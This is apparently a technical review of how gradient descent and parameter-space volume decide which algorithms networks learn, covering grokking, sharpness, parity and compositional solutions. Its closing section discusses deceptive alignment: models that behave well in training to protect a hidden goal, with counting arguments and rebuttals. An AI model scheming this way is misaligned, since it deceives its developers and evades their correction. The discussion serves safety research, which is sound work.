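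These networks all compute the same function, so testing their outputs could not have revealed the differences. Whether stretching an input and then shrinking it counts as a different algorithm depends on the level of description, as it does for Clock and Pizza. At the finest level of description, the experiments show that SGD can select an internal computation based on factors unrelated to the function.

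The theory identifies the solutions with the lowest entropic loss, but does not prove that SGD converges to them. Its predictions differed from the experimental results when the inputs and the noise varied most along different directions. The experiments used fresh examples at every step, a constant step size and plain SGD, so they don't show what happens with momentum, Adam or a fixed dataset.

### When SGD prefers sharp solutions

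In the one-dimensional example, the solution with the least gradient noise is also the flattest. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) shows that this agreement is a special case. For squared error, the trace of the Hessian near a minimum is a sum over outputs of how strongly each one responds to changes in the weights. The gradient noise is the same sum, with each term multiplied by the variance of that output's label noise. SGD can therefore reduce the gradient noise by making outputs with noisy labels less sensitive, even if those with little label noise become much more sensitive.

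Xu and colleagues solved this exactly for deep linear networks that learn a linear rule from noisy labels. Such networks have infinitely many solutions, some arbitrarily sharp, but all those with the lowest entropic loss have the same sharpness, measured by the trace. They are the flattest solutions only if the label noise is equal across outputs. When the noise is unequal, their sharpness in a network with *D* layers lies between constant multiples of *D*√κ and *D*κ, where κ is the largest noise variance divided by the smallest. Their sharpness therefore grows without limit as κ increases.

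In the copying network with two layers and two outputs, each direction contributes *a*² + 1/*a*² to the trace. This contribution is smallest at *a* = 1, but SGD is biased toward *a*⁴ = λ. If one output has 100 times the noise variance of the other, the solution SGD is biased toward has 2.3 times the lowest possible trace. With 10,000 times the variance, it has 18 times the lowest possible trace.

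This result may explain why researchers have seen sharpness both rise and fall during training. If SGD moves toward a fixed level of sharpness, runs that start below that level get sharper and runs that start above it get flatter, so neither trend shows a general bias toward sharp or flat solutions.

Xu and colleagues found that sharpness also increased with the imbalance of the label noise in nonlinear networks, as predicted. They saw this in two-layer ReLU networks (including ones trained on MNIST), recurrent networks and transformers, for both regression and classification. Sharpness levelled off when the imbalance was very large, which they attribute to runs too short to reach the sharpest solutions. In a linear network, sharpness stopped rising when they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, which is good evidence that batch noise caused the rise.

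They suggest that the same effect could make transformers sharper when they learn language, because words such as "the" are often easy to predict while nouns and verbs are not. That is plausible but untested in large language models.

The result also limits the argument from hops between valleys, which assumes that the noise is proportional to the curvature. This assumption fails when some outputs have much noisier labels than others. Yang and colleagues say that their qualitative result would hold for any noise that increases with curvature, but unequal label noise can violate even this weaker condition.

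The entropic loss is an approximation for small, stable steps, so it cannot describe training at the edge of stability. Xu and colleagues allow that very large steps might suppress the preference for sharpness. This seems likely, since training with step size η cannot settle in a solution whose sharpness exceeds 2/η.

A more basic limitation is that, with squared error, the entropic loss cannot distinguish between solutions that fit every example exactly. The gradient for each example is proportional to the remaining error on that example, so at an exact fit all these gradients are zero, and so is the noise term. The entropic loss can still influence which of these solutions training approaches while errors remain. Its effect should last longer in models that never fit all their data, such as large language models.

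### Low-loss volume and basins of attraction

These mechanisms are one reason a large low-loss region may attract few training runs. Another is the shape of the loss landscape outside the region, which matters even for gradient descent without noise. Suppose a network has one weight between 0 and 10. The loss is near zero from 0 to 3, rises to a ridge just past 3, and then slopes down all the way to a valley 0.1 wide at the far end. The wide region makes up about 97% of the low-loss length, but about 70% of runs from uniformly distributed starting points end in the narrow valley.

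In high dimensions, a basin of attraction can look very different from the region around its minimum. *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction* (2016), a study of physical energy landscapes, describes basins with most of their volume far from the minimum, at distances where the vast majority of points belong to other basins. *Basins with tentacles* (2021) compares such basins to an octopus. A straight line from the minimum leaves the basin and re-enters it farther out, as if crossing a tentacle.

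*The tentacles landscape* (2026) proves that, in a model of coupled oscillators, the compact part of the basin around each stable state, the "head", holds a vanishing share of the basin's volume as the number of oscillators grows. Researchers who had sampled only near the stable states got the wrong relation between a state and the size of its basin. *Basins with tentacles* argues that such basins should be common in high-dimensional systems. If neural networks have them too, even a perfect measurement of the region around a trained network would miss most of the starting points that lead to it.

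Measuring a basin of attraction directly means drawing starting weights at random, training a network to the end from each, and counting how many reach the solution of interest. Mingard and colleagues' million runs on handwritten digits are in effect such a measurement for a small task. If training reaches a solution from only one start in a million, it takes about three million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing that solution at least once.

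Wu and colleagues ran each of their settings six times, and all six runs were good. With so few runs, bad solutions could still attract up to 39% of starting points at the 95% confidence level. Pooling all 48 runs lowers this limit to about 6%.

Batch noise also complicates the definition of a basin of attraction. Yang and colleagues found that repeated SGD runs from the same starting weights ended in separate valleys. Each starting point therefore has a probability of leading to each solution, and a solution's basin size is that probability averaged over all starting points.

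The measurement of starting points that Scherlis and Belrose propose could take less compute, because it would use the training Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the starting weights. The Jacobian shows how far one can move the starting weights in each direction before the trained network changes noticeably. One could use this to estimate the size of the surrounding region of starting points that lead to the same behaviour, without training a network from each of them. But the derivatives describe only the neighbourhood of one starting point, so the estimate could miss most of the basin if it has tentacles.

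## Tasks where the competing algorithms are known

For most networks, nobody knows exactly which algorithm the weights carry out, so experiments on image classifiers can only compare test scores. On a few small tasks, researchers know the possible algorithms and can tell which one a network has learned. They can then measure the size of the basin around the network's weights, or change the training procedure and see whether the network learns a different algorithm.

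### Two ways to learn modular addition

The best-studied task is modular addition, in which the network receives two whole numbers *a* and *b* from 0 to *p* − 1 and must output the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by *p*. With *p* = 53, there are 53² = 2,809 possible pairs. The network trains on some of these, often 30% to 40%, and is tested on the rest. Each number is represented as a list of 53 digits, all zero except for a one at that number's position, so the input doesn't encode the fact that 7 comes after 6.

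A network can memorise the training questions while its first-layer weights stay close to their random starting values. The hidden units give each pair of numbers an arbitrary pattern of activations, and the output layer learns which answer belongs to each pattern. The network fails on new pairs because their patterns are arbitrary too.

The general solution places the numbers around a circle. Suppose each hidden unit squares its total input. One unit can give the number *a* the weight cos(ω*a* + φ) and the number *b* the weight cos(ω*b* + ψ), where ω = 2π*k*/*p* and the whole number *k* is the unit's frequency. Squaring the sum of these weights produces a product, which equals

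$$2\cos(\omega a+\varphi)\cos(\omega b+\psi)=\cos\big(\omega(a+b)+\varphi+\psi\big)+\cos\big(\omega(a-b)+\varphi-\psi\big)$$

The first term on the right depends only on the sum *a* + *b*. Let the unit's outgoing weight to each possible answer *c* be cos(ω*c* + φ + ψ). If many units share a frequency and their values of φ and ψ are evenly spread, adding their contributions cancels every term except a multiple of cos(ω(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This is largest when *c* is the correct answer, and because the cosine repeats every *p* steps, the wrap-around needs no separate step.

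Networks combine several frequencies because a single frequency barely separates neighbouring answers. With *p* = 53 and *k* = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.993. Adding a second frequency, *k* = 13, raises the correct answer's score to 2 and the highest score for a wrong answer to 1.88, so the gap grows from 0.007 to 0.12.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues found that a network's settings affect how it combines the angles. They trained transformers and varied how freely the network could learn its attention, which controls how much each position draws on the others. When attention was uniform, the network could only average the two numbers' representations, and it learned the Pizza algorithm. Fully learned attention also let it multiply them, as the Clock algorithm requires, and it learned the Clock. Between these extremes, the algorithm it learned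 switched sharply as the attention setting or the width changed. Some networks ran several such circuits in parallel.

The task was the same throughout, so the data alone do not determine the algorithm. Changing the architecture also changes parameter space, but Zhong and colleagues did not measure how much of that space each algorithm occupies. Their result is therefore compatible with the volume hypothesis but does not test it.

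### The learning coefficient during grokking

Cullen and colleagues tracked the LLC, the exponent that sets how fast a basin's volume shrinks with the loss threshold, while networks grokked modular addition. In their main experiment, they trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 squaring units on 40% of the questions for modulus *p* = 53, using 100 random seeds. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately. During the long delay that followed, the average LLC rose to a peak and then fell as test accuracy climbed. The LLC was calculated only from training examples, but it showed a change that training accuracy did not. Runs with other moduli, widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay gave similar curves.

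Cullen and colleagues interpret the fall as a move from a memorising basin to a simpler, more degenerate one. Larger learning rates gave lower peaks and less delay before generalisation, which fits this picture if training with large steps avoids the least degenerate regions. They offer that link as an interpretation and do not derive it.

The fall in the local learning coefficient (LLC) is good evidence that the landscape around the network changes, but the estimates are crude. Estimates for one trained network varied by orders of magnitude across sampler settings, so only comparisons with fixed settings mean much. The estimator multiplies the average rise in loss by 30, so an LLC of 27,000 would require the sampler to reach parameters with an average loss about 900 higher than the trained network's. That is far worse than the loss of a network that always outputs zero.

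A slope in the loss lowers the LLC estimate, so a slope that fades during training would make the LLC appear to rise. This might contribute to the rise before the peak, but it cannot explain the fall after it.

### Checking the theory's ranking

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas intended to show that the general solution has the lower LLC, but the formulas do not show this with the numbers from their main experiment.

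The estimate for the memorising solution treats the first layer as frozen and counts only the output weights. This puts the local learning coefficient (LLC) between *p*(2*p* − 1)/2 and *pK*/2, where *K* is the number of hidden units. With *p* = 53 and *K* = 1,024, the range is 2,783 to 27,136. The upper figure applies because squaring random combinations of the inputs can produce more than 1,024 independent patterns across the training pairs, so all 1,024 units count.

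For the general solution, they let both layers vary and assume that the hidden units have no special relations to each other. Each unit then contributes 3*p* − 1 independent directions, and the LLC is

$$\lambda=\frac{K(3p-1)}{2}=\frac{1{,}024\times158}{2}=80{,}896$$

This is about three times the highest figure for memorising, so the formulas rank the two solutions in the wrong order. Half of the network's 162,816 weights is 81,408, so the formula implies that the general solution has almost no degeneracy apart from one rescaling per unit.

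Cullen and colleagues note that a trained network might effectively use fewer distinct units than it has, which would lower its LLC. Each unit contributes 79 to the LLC, so the general solution would have to use no more than 343 distinct units out of 1,024 to fall below 27,136, and no more than 35 to fall below 2,783. In an appendix, they explain why fewer units would give a lower LLC, but do not calculate how many the modular addition solution needs. They also note that special relations between units can lower the LLC further. The Fourier solution has such relations, since many units share a frequency, but Cullen and colleagues do not calculate their effect.

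Their own experiments make it less likely that the networks use only a very small number of distinct units. The final LLC grew in proportion to network width, which they take as evidence that wide networks are more than a small solution plus redundant units. But the LLC would also grow in proportion to width if a network always used a third of its units, so the ranking could still be right.

The two formulas also describe different models, which is a more serious problem. One fixes the first layer and the other lets it vary, so much of the difference between 27,136 and 80,896 comes from counting different weights. The model with the fixed first layer also generally cannot fit the training set exactly, because its output layer has only 1,024 adjustable weights per answer for about 1,124 training pairs.

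The figure of 80,896 is also too high for this task. With 53 outputs on each of 1,124 pairs, a network has to match about 59,600 numbers. By the same counting that Hebbar used for solution sets, an exact fit normally restricts the weights in at most that many directions, which limits the LLC of the training loss to half that number, about 29,800. Even training on all 2,809 pairs would limit it to about 74,400. The formula exceeds these limits because it assumes that the data determine every coefficient of the network's quadratic functions. However, the coefficients that link two different values of *a* never affect an answer, because each input contains only one value of *a*.

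The case for a lower LLC after grokking therefore rests on the measurements. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) gives an example of how comparing different models can mislead. On a wave-fitting task, a wide ReLU network memorised the data while a linear model built from waves generalised, yet the ReLU network had the lower LLC. Its many redundant weights outweighed the simplicity of the linear model's solution.

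Lakkapragada also tested whether the theory could predict how long grokking takes. Grokking occurred in 168 of 500 networks trained with *p* = 53. The change in free energy, which combines fit and complexity, was only weakly related to the time between memorising and generalising. This is not surprising, because in the chemical law that inspired the test, a reaction's speed depends on the energy barrier between two states, not on how much lower the final state's energy is. Lakkapragada suggests estimating that barrier directly.

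### Why local volume shrinks when the LLC falls

Fan and colleagues found the opposite trend in local volume, which shrank steadily while their network grokked modular arithmetic. The general solution looks broader than the memorising one when measured by the LLC, but narrower when measured by local volume.

Grokking can lower both the LLC and the size of the low-loss region. Suppose that before grokking, the loss near the solution is *a*² + *b*², where *a* and *b* are two of the network's weights. Afterwards it is 10⁶*a*², and *b* can take any value between −1 and 1. The LLC falls from 1 to 1/2 because the loss no longer depends on *b*. At a loss threshold of 0.01, which Fan and colleagues used for this task, the area of the low-loss region also falls, from 0.031 to 0.0004, because the loss is much steeper along *a*. The region after grokking is larger only at thresholds below about 10⁻⁶.

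Cullen and colleagues saw signs of this kind of change late in training. The trace of the Hessian fell with the LLC during grokking but started to rise once test accuracy levelled off, while the LLC kept falling. They suggest that training was flattening the loss in some directions and steepening it in the others. This explains how the measures can diverge after grokking, but not why local volume was already shrinking before test accuracy rose.

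The way Fan and colleagues sampled directions may explain some of that earlier shrinkage, because random directions can miss the extra volume that unused weights add to the basin. Scaling each step to the size of the weights makes this worse. If weight decay has shrunk an unused unit's weights almost to zero, the steps barely move them, even though much larger changes would barely raise the loss.

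The two experiments also used different networks and amounts of data. Neither measured both quantities on the same run, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the measures and how much from the networks.

Fan and colleagues use the steady decline in volume to reject the idea that grokking happens when training wanders randomly among many small memorising basins until it finds a rare large one. If that were so, volume should increase at the end. The decline fits better with evidence that the network builds the general circuit gradually throughout the delay. Fan and colleagues also cite work in which networks became easier to compress during grokking. A solution can therefore be simple as an algorithm while tolerating only small changes to its weights.

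### Grokking as slow relaxation

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) explain the delay in grokking by comparing training to the formation of glass in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* A liquid that cools quickly can solidify before its atoms reach a stable arrangement, and may then take a very long time to relax. In this comparison, the weights correspond to the positions of the atoms and the training loss to the energy. Gradient descent lowers the loss so fast that the network gets stuck in a memorising state, and the network then relaxes slowly towards states that generalise.

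They used Wang-Landau sampling, which estimates how much parameter space has each level of performance, on transformers trained on arithmetic. At low training loss, the parameter settings that generalised occupied more space in total. This advantage was much larger than members of the same group had found on tasks without grokking. They also found no entropy barrier between memorising and generalising, meaning that volume did not dip at intermediate test accuracies. If so, the delay in generalising comes from slow movement through parameter space, not from waiting for a rare jump between separate basins.

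This result concerns total volume, which also depends on how many general solutions there are, so it is consistent with the shrinking local volumes that Fan and colleagues measured. For *p* = 53, there are only 65,780 ways to choose five of the 26 distinct frequencies, which is too few to offset a large difference in local volume. The phases φ and ψ could add much more because they can vary continuously.

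Weight decay can explain grokking without appealing to basin volume. When the decay is weak, gradient descent first fits the data almost as if there were no decay. It then drifts through the set of solutions towards smaller weights, over a time inversely proportional to the strength of the decay. If the general solution can fit the data with smaller weights than the memorising one, this drift is enough to produce grokking.

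Small weights are not essential for generalisation, however. In a talk on the same work, Yang, Zhang and colleagues described WanD, an optimiser based on the Wang-Landau method. It learned general solutions with large weights, without a delay and without any constraint on the weights. Zhang and colleagues present this as a counterexample to theories that attribute grokking only to the size of the weights. The counterexample is convincing, but it does not show that volume drives grokking under ordinary optimisers. WanD explores parameter space in a way that favours large-volume states, and SGD and Adam have not been shown to do the same.

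### When training leaves the simpler solution

Other small tasks show transitions in the opposite direction, from a simple solution to a more complex one that fits better. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a tiny network that is trained to compress several input features into two numbers and reconstruct them. Its weights can arrange the features as the corners of a regular polygon. With five features in a pentagon, neighbours are 72° apart, so reading out one feature also picks up about 31% of the next. The network's biases and ReLUs can suppress some of this interference.

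Chen and colleagues calculated the loss for such polygons and estimated their LLCs. They used these to compare Bayesian transitions, in which the posterior moves from one polygon to another as the amount of data increases, with training-time transitions, in which SGD moves between polygons as it takes more steps on a fixed dataset. The same polygons appeared in both kinds of transition, which generally went from high loss and low complexity to low loss and high complexity. They conjectured that the transitions seen in training have Bayesian counterparts.

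This is better evidence for the role of the LLC than a curve from a single task, because theory identified the candidate solutions in advance. It does not establish that SGD samples from the posterior, since the two processes can reach the same solutions for different reasons. Lakkapragada trained 60 networks of this type and again tried to predict from free energy when transitions would occur. The test was inconclusive because the direction of the relation depended on how the transitions were detected.

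Bayesian theory also predicts that a simple solution that fits all the data becomes more strongly preferred as the amount of data grows. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, Opus and Lu (2026) trained groups of 16 transformers on modular addition with *p* = 113. When trained on 25% of the questions, no network generalised within 40,000 passes through the data. With 30%, 11 did, and with 40%, all 16 did. This increase fits the prediction, but each group trained on a different random selection of questions, which may have contributed to it. The paper's main experiment, a comparison of the weights of independently trained networks before and after grokking, failed because the code that matched up their hidden units changed what the networks computed.

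Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, found that training can also replace a solution with one that generalises less widely. They gave transformers lists of examples (*x*, *y*) in which *y* was a weighted sum of the entries of *x* plus noise. The weights were fixed within a list but varied between lists, and the transformer had to infer them from the examples. During training, each set of weights, or task, came from a fixed collection.

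One solution is ridge regression, a standard way of estimating the weights that also works for tasks outside the collection. The other compares the examples with each task in the collection and averages the tasks' predictions, giving more influence to the tasks that fit best. This second solution is more accurate on the training tasks but can fail on new ones. If the collection contained only the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), it could not predict correctly for a task with weights (2, 2).

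With a medium-sized collection of training tasks, the transformers first behaved like ridge regression and later switched to the specialised solution. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The complexity of ridge regression doesn't depend on the number of training tasks, while the specialised solution has to store information about each one. When the collection is large enough, ridge regression is simpler, so the transformers learn it first, but the better fit of the specialised solution eventually outweighs its added complexity. Their LLC estimates supported this explanation.

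Grokking therefore improves generalisation, while this switch worsens it. The same trade-off could still explain both, because the two solutions fit the training data about equally well only in grokking.

### Parity and isolated solutions

The parity of a string of zeros and ones is whether the number of ones is odd or even. A short program can compute parity, and a transformer can represent it, but transformers have persistent trouble learning it for long strings. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain why parity occupies so little of a transformer's parameter space.

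The reason is the function's sensitivity, which is the number of positions where changing one bit changes the answer. Changing any bit changes the parity, so a string of 101 bits has sensitivity 101. The majority function outputs whether a string has more ones than zeros, so changing one bit matters only when the count is nearly tied. Its average sensitivity at the same length is about 8.

A transformer's attention averages information across positions, so the effect of a single bit tends to shrink as the string gets longer. To compute parity, the network has to amplify these small effects enough that flipping any one bit reverses the answer. This also amplifies small changes in the weights. Hahn and Rofin proved that transformers with outputs sensitive to many parts of a long input must be at isolated points in parameter space, where slight changes to the weights change the function. In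 their experiments, the loss around parity solutions also got sharper as strings got longer.

The result shows that volume depends on what the architecture can compute robustly as well as on program length, so an algorithm with a short program can still have a small volume. It also explains why writing out intermediate steps helps a transformer compute parity. If the transformer records the parity so far, each step combines only that value and the next bit, so no step depends directly on the whole string.

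The theorem applies to any algorithm that computes parity in a single pass, so it does not predict which of these algorithms training would produce. It also describes only the region around each solution, not how many solutions there are. It does clearly predict a failure of training that researchers observe.

### Changing only the learning rule

If the sizes of low-loss regions determine what a network learns, changing the learning rule that updates its weights should make little difference. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, tested this on modular addition with *p* = 31, using networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units. They compared learning rules on the same data and starting weights, so the low-loss regions of parameter space were the same for each rule.

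Their main change concerned the gradients of the first hidden layer. Ordinary training gives some units much larger gradients than others. The altered rule keeps the direction of each unit's gradient but gives them all the same length:

$$\tilde g_j = g_j\,\frac{\bar g}{\lVert g_j\rVert}$$

where *g*ⱼ is the gradient of the weights coming into unit *j* and ḡ is the average length of these gradients across the layer. Both versions then passed the gradients to Adam.

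The effective number of units, (Σ*a*ⱼ)²/Σ*a*ⱼ², where *a*ⱼ is the size of unit *j*'s outgoing weights, measures how widely a network spreads its computation. It is four for four equally strong units, and falls to two if two of them lose their outgoing weights. In a network with 256 units, the effective number was about 154 after ordinary training and 254 after training with the altered rule. In a network with 2,048 units per layer, it was 332 and 2,046, respectively.

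The networks still learned the same Fourier-based algorithm. Training loss differed by only a few percent, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. But the difference in circuits had practical effects. Removing the most important units one at a time brought accuracy below 50% after 23 removals in the ordinary network and 61 in the other. The ordinary network also learned subtraction more than twice as fast when trained further, largely because it could use its idle units.

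Weight decay explains the difference. In the ordinary version, the optimiser adds the decay term to the gradient before Adam rescales the result. Where the gradient is small, decay dominates the update and the unit's weights shrink. Sager and colleagues confirmed this by adjusting only the decay for each unit, which spread the computation just as widely. When they equalised the gradients but left each unit's ratio of gradient to decay unchanged, the circuit stayed concentrated.

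The volume hypothesis would predict the ordinary outcome. About 84 of the first layer's units were nearly unused, and each had 62 incoming weights, so more than 5,000 weights were almost free to vary. But Sager and colleagues traced the idle units to the balance between gradients and decay, and could remove them without changing the loss landscape. Training can therefore end in a highly degenerate solution for reasons other than its volume.

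The idle units may also account for some of the fall in the LLC during grokking. The ordinary networks used nearly all their units when they first fitted the training data, but the effective share of units had fallen to between 59% and 67% by the time test accuracy reached 95%. Networks trained with equal gradients also grok, so measuring their LLC would show how much of the fall comes from idle units and how much from the general algorithm.

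The ranking that Cullen and colleagues claim requires that at most a third of the units be distinct. Sager and colleagues found that the effective number of units was 60% of the total at a width of 256 but only 16% at a width of 2,048, so the ranking could hold for a wide network. It remains unproven, because units with large outgoing weights need not be distinct and the two studies used different architectures.

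Some learning rules changed the learned algorithm as well as the circuit. Sager and colleagues tried sign-SGD, which keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient, and feedback alignment, which replaces part of the usual gradient calculation with fixed random weights. Networks trained with these rules fitted the training data but had almost no test accuracy after 15,000 passes through it. Longer training might have helped, but ordinary training found the general solution in the same loss landscape within that time.

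The learning rules that failed left large weights in directions that did not affect the training outputs. The size of this leftover component averaged between 5.3 and 8.5 in the networks that grokked and between 26 and 135 in those that only memorised. This fits the weight-decay explanation of grokking, in which decay has to remove those weights after the network has fitted the data. It also shows that the sizes of low-loss regions do not alone determine which algorithm a network learns, because the learning rule affects which starting points lead to each region.

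### Compositional solutions

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies solutions that are known to exist but that ordinary training rarely finds. It uses images of a skull, a butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small evolved network draws each picture by calculating every pixel's colour from its coordinates. These networks tend to be compositional, meaning they build the picture from reusable parts, such as a feature that makes the skull symmetrical.

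An ordinary network can contain an exact copy of a compositional solution, but training it by gradient descent to draw the same picture usually produces a fractured solution, in which many overlapping units share each part of the work. Do and colleagues got closer to a compositional solution by repeatedly removing units that behaved like others in the same layer and then training further. In one case, this reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343. Other pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not bring the network closer to a compositional solution.

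They explain the failure of ordinary training partly by volume. For a network with *L* hidden layers of *W* units and a task made of *P* parts, their proof gives an upper limit on the share of low-loss parameter space that compositional solutions occupy:

$$\rho \le \frac{W!}{(W-P)!\;W^{PL}}$$

The limit falls quickly as the network gets wider or deeper, because the number of ways to duplicate and scatter the parts grows faster than the number of ways to keep them separate. The proof relies on rough counts of these arrangements, so the trend is more credible than the exact values.

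Do and colleagues' own numbers are inconsistent with their further claim that this share approaches 1 at the best width and depth, which would leave training with no other kind of solution to find. For three parts, the best size is two layers of six units, which gives a limit of 120/6⁶, or about 0.0026, as their table also shows. The formula in their main text has a smaller exponent and gives 0.56, but that formula doesn't match their proof, and 0.56 is still well below 1.

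Compositional solutions were flatter than fractured ones in every architecture tested, as measured by the trace of the Hessian. This was expected because changing the weights for one part of a compositional solution leaves the other parts intact. Solutions of one kind can each lie in a flat region and still be rare overall, so local flatness and total volume can favour different algorithms.

To test the predicted best size, Do and colleagues trained networks to combine three striped patterns, with ten random starts for each width and depth. The proportion of networks that became compositional peaked at a width of six, as predicted. This proportion measures where training ends, although Do and colleagues treat it as a measurement of volume. If training sampled solutions by volume, and compositional solutions held at most 0.0026 of the volume, ten runs would have less than a 3% chance of producing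 any compositional networks. They appeared regularly, so either the 0.0026 limit is wrong or training strongly favours them for some other reason, such as their flatness.

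## What basin size has been taken to say about deceptive algorithms

On small tasks, researchers can check which of several algorithms a network has learned. Some AI safety researchers have tried to predict which algorithms much more capable systems would learn. They ask whether training would produce a model that behaves well only because good behaviour serves a hidden aim, which they call deceptive alignment or scheming. Such a model might have a goal unrelated to its task, infer that it is in training, and give the answers its developers want so that training does not change that goal.

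A schemer and an honest model can behave identically throughout training and so have the same training loss. Which one training produces depends on its other inductive biases, which the volume hypothesis is meant to describe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rates deceptive alignment as "very unlikely to plausible", depending on those biases and on how people use the model.

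### The counting argument

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) argues that if the result of training depends heavily on the path, one has to follow the steps by which a goal develops, but that only the properties of the finished algorithm matter if different runs converge on much the same solution. The counting argument applies to the second case. Hubinger leaned slightly towards that case, partly because Mingard and colleagues had found that SGD and random sampling produce functions with similar probabilities.

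It compares three kinds of model that all understand what their developers want, using Buck Shlegeris's analogy of people who follow the Bible. Christ follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, so he has to identify the right book and read it correctly. Pascal cares about something else and obeys to avoid punishment. There is essentially one way to be a Christ and several ways to be a Luther, but a Pascal can have almost any long-term goal, so most candidates are Pascals.

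Hubinger also gives a version of the argument based on simplicity. It assumes that a model consists of knowledge of the world, a planning procedure and a goal. All three kinds of model need the same knowledge and planning, so they differ only in the goal. An honest model has to specify the intended goal or a reliable pointer to it, which takes more bits the more complicated the goal is. A deceptive model can have the simplest possible long-term goal and infer from its knowledge what the developers want. Hubinger's best guess is that gradient descent favours deception by default, but the size of the advantage is unknown. It could be 10 bits (a factor of about 1,000) or 10,000 bits (a factor of about 10^3,010).

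A preference for faster algorithms would disfavour deception, because a schemer has to take extra steps to reason from its own goal to the desired behaviour. Hubinger doubts that this preference will help much. In a translation experiment, the smallest networks that could fit the training data generalised worst, which suggests that developers will move away from methods that favour minimal computation. This evidence is indirect because the experiment varied network size, not the number of reasoning steps.

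Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives a subjective probability of about 25% that standard training of a goal-directed model somewhat better than humans would produce a power-seeking schemer. But Carlsmith does not accept the strict counting argument, which infers "probably a schemer" directly from "more possible schemers". That step assumes every model is equally likely. Training may favor some models over others, just as a diner who prefers Mexican food may choose it even in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one.

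Carlsmith also shows how quickly selection can overcome a large majority of schemer-like goals. If there were 2^100 of them for every other goal, but each step of gradient descent could at least halve the set of candidates, the benefit of selecting a non-schemer would only have to justify 100 extra steps, which is few in a large training run. Carlsmith relies instead on a "hazy" version of the counting argument, in which many goals could lead to scheming and, without a good reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight.

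### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. Their example is an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A function that fits the training problems can give any of the 19,999 possible sums as its answer to each new problem. If all such functions were equally likely, the network would get about one new problem in 19,999 right, but networks trained on this task do generalise.

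Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour one. The result depends on how one divides up the outcomes. The principle gives the right answer when applied to the faces of a die, but when applied to the angles at which a die could come to rest, it predicts that dice will often balance on a corner. They also deny that a network is likely to contain a separate goal that one could swap for another, and they put the probability that scheming emerges on its own at perhaps 0.1% or less.

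The overfitting example is a strong objection to counting functions or goals one by one. Functions differ enormously in how much parameter space they occupy, so the number of possible goals is weak evidence about the volume of the networks that have them.

In the comments on the post, Hubinger and others defended a corrected counting argument, which counts specifications of algorithms instead of functions. A short specification leaves spare bits that can take any value, so it has more versions than a long one. Simple general rules therefore have more versions than memorisation, and the argument correctly predicts that networks generalise. One commenter concluded that the counting and simplicity arguments are equivalent. A program that begins with "the goal is" and then reads whatever random bits come next is shorter than one that goes on to specify helpfulness, and nearly all of its versions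 have the wrong goal.

This reply defeats the comparison with overfitting, but it makes the argument depend on facts about parameter space that nobody in the exchange supplied. Even the claim that there is only one Christ is false in parameter space, because swapping hidden units or rescaling weights gives every algorithm many equivalent parameter settings.

Evidence that networks generalise also does not show that training avoids schemers, because a schemer need not have memorised anything and can have the same goal during training and afterwards. A later review of the post cites a more relevant case, in which an agent was trained on a video game where a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this, although astronomically many other rules would also have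 fitted those episodes. A commenter replied that extra examples cannot rule out any goal if the agent is capable of scheming, because it would give the right answers whatever its goal. The game is therefore good evidence about simple agents but much weaker evidence about systems that know they are in training.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a forum post, uses Bertrand's paradox to explain the wider problem. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circle, 1/2 if its midpoint is a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point in the whole disc. "Random" has no definite meaning here until someone specifies the sampling process. In the discussion below the post, its author grants that counting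 gives some evidence about AI goals, but weaker evidence the further the count is from how training works.

The volume hypothesis measures regions of weights under the initialisation distribution, which specifies a random process. Bertrand's paradox therefore does not make the volume of deceptive networks meaningless. But nobody can calculate that volume from a list of goals, and SGD's chance of finding a deceptive network may not match it.

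### What deception costs in parameters

A small calculation shows why the number of goals does not settle the matter. Suppose there are *N* deceptive goals for every honest one, all equally easy to specify, and that each deceptive algorithm needs *D* extra bits for the reasoning that connects its goal to good behaviour. If every extra bit halves an algorithm's share of parameter space, then

$$\frac{\text{volume of deceptive solutions}}{\text{volume of honest solutions}} = N \cdot 2^{-D}$$

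If *N* = 2^100, deceptive solutions have about a billion times the volume of honest ones when *D* is 70, and about a billionth of the volume when *D* is 130. If each weight has 256 equally likely values, fixing one takes 8 bits, so fixing 13 extra weights would add 104 bits to *D*, more than enough to cancel the factor of 2^100 from the number of goals.

The result therefore depends on whether deception needs weights of its own. Hubinger argues that it needs almost none, because any capable model already has the knowledge and planning ability, and a schemer can work out what its developers want while it runs, holding that information in activations instead of additional weights. Carlsmith stresses that schemers have to do reasoning that other models do not, and thinks some of it, such as deciding when to stop cooperating, might require extra weights.

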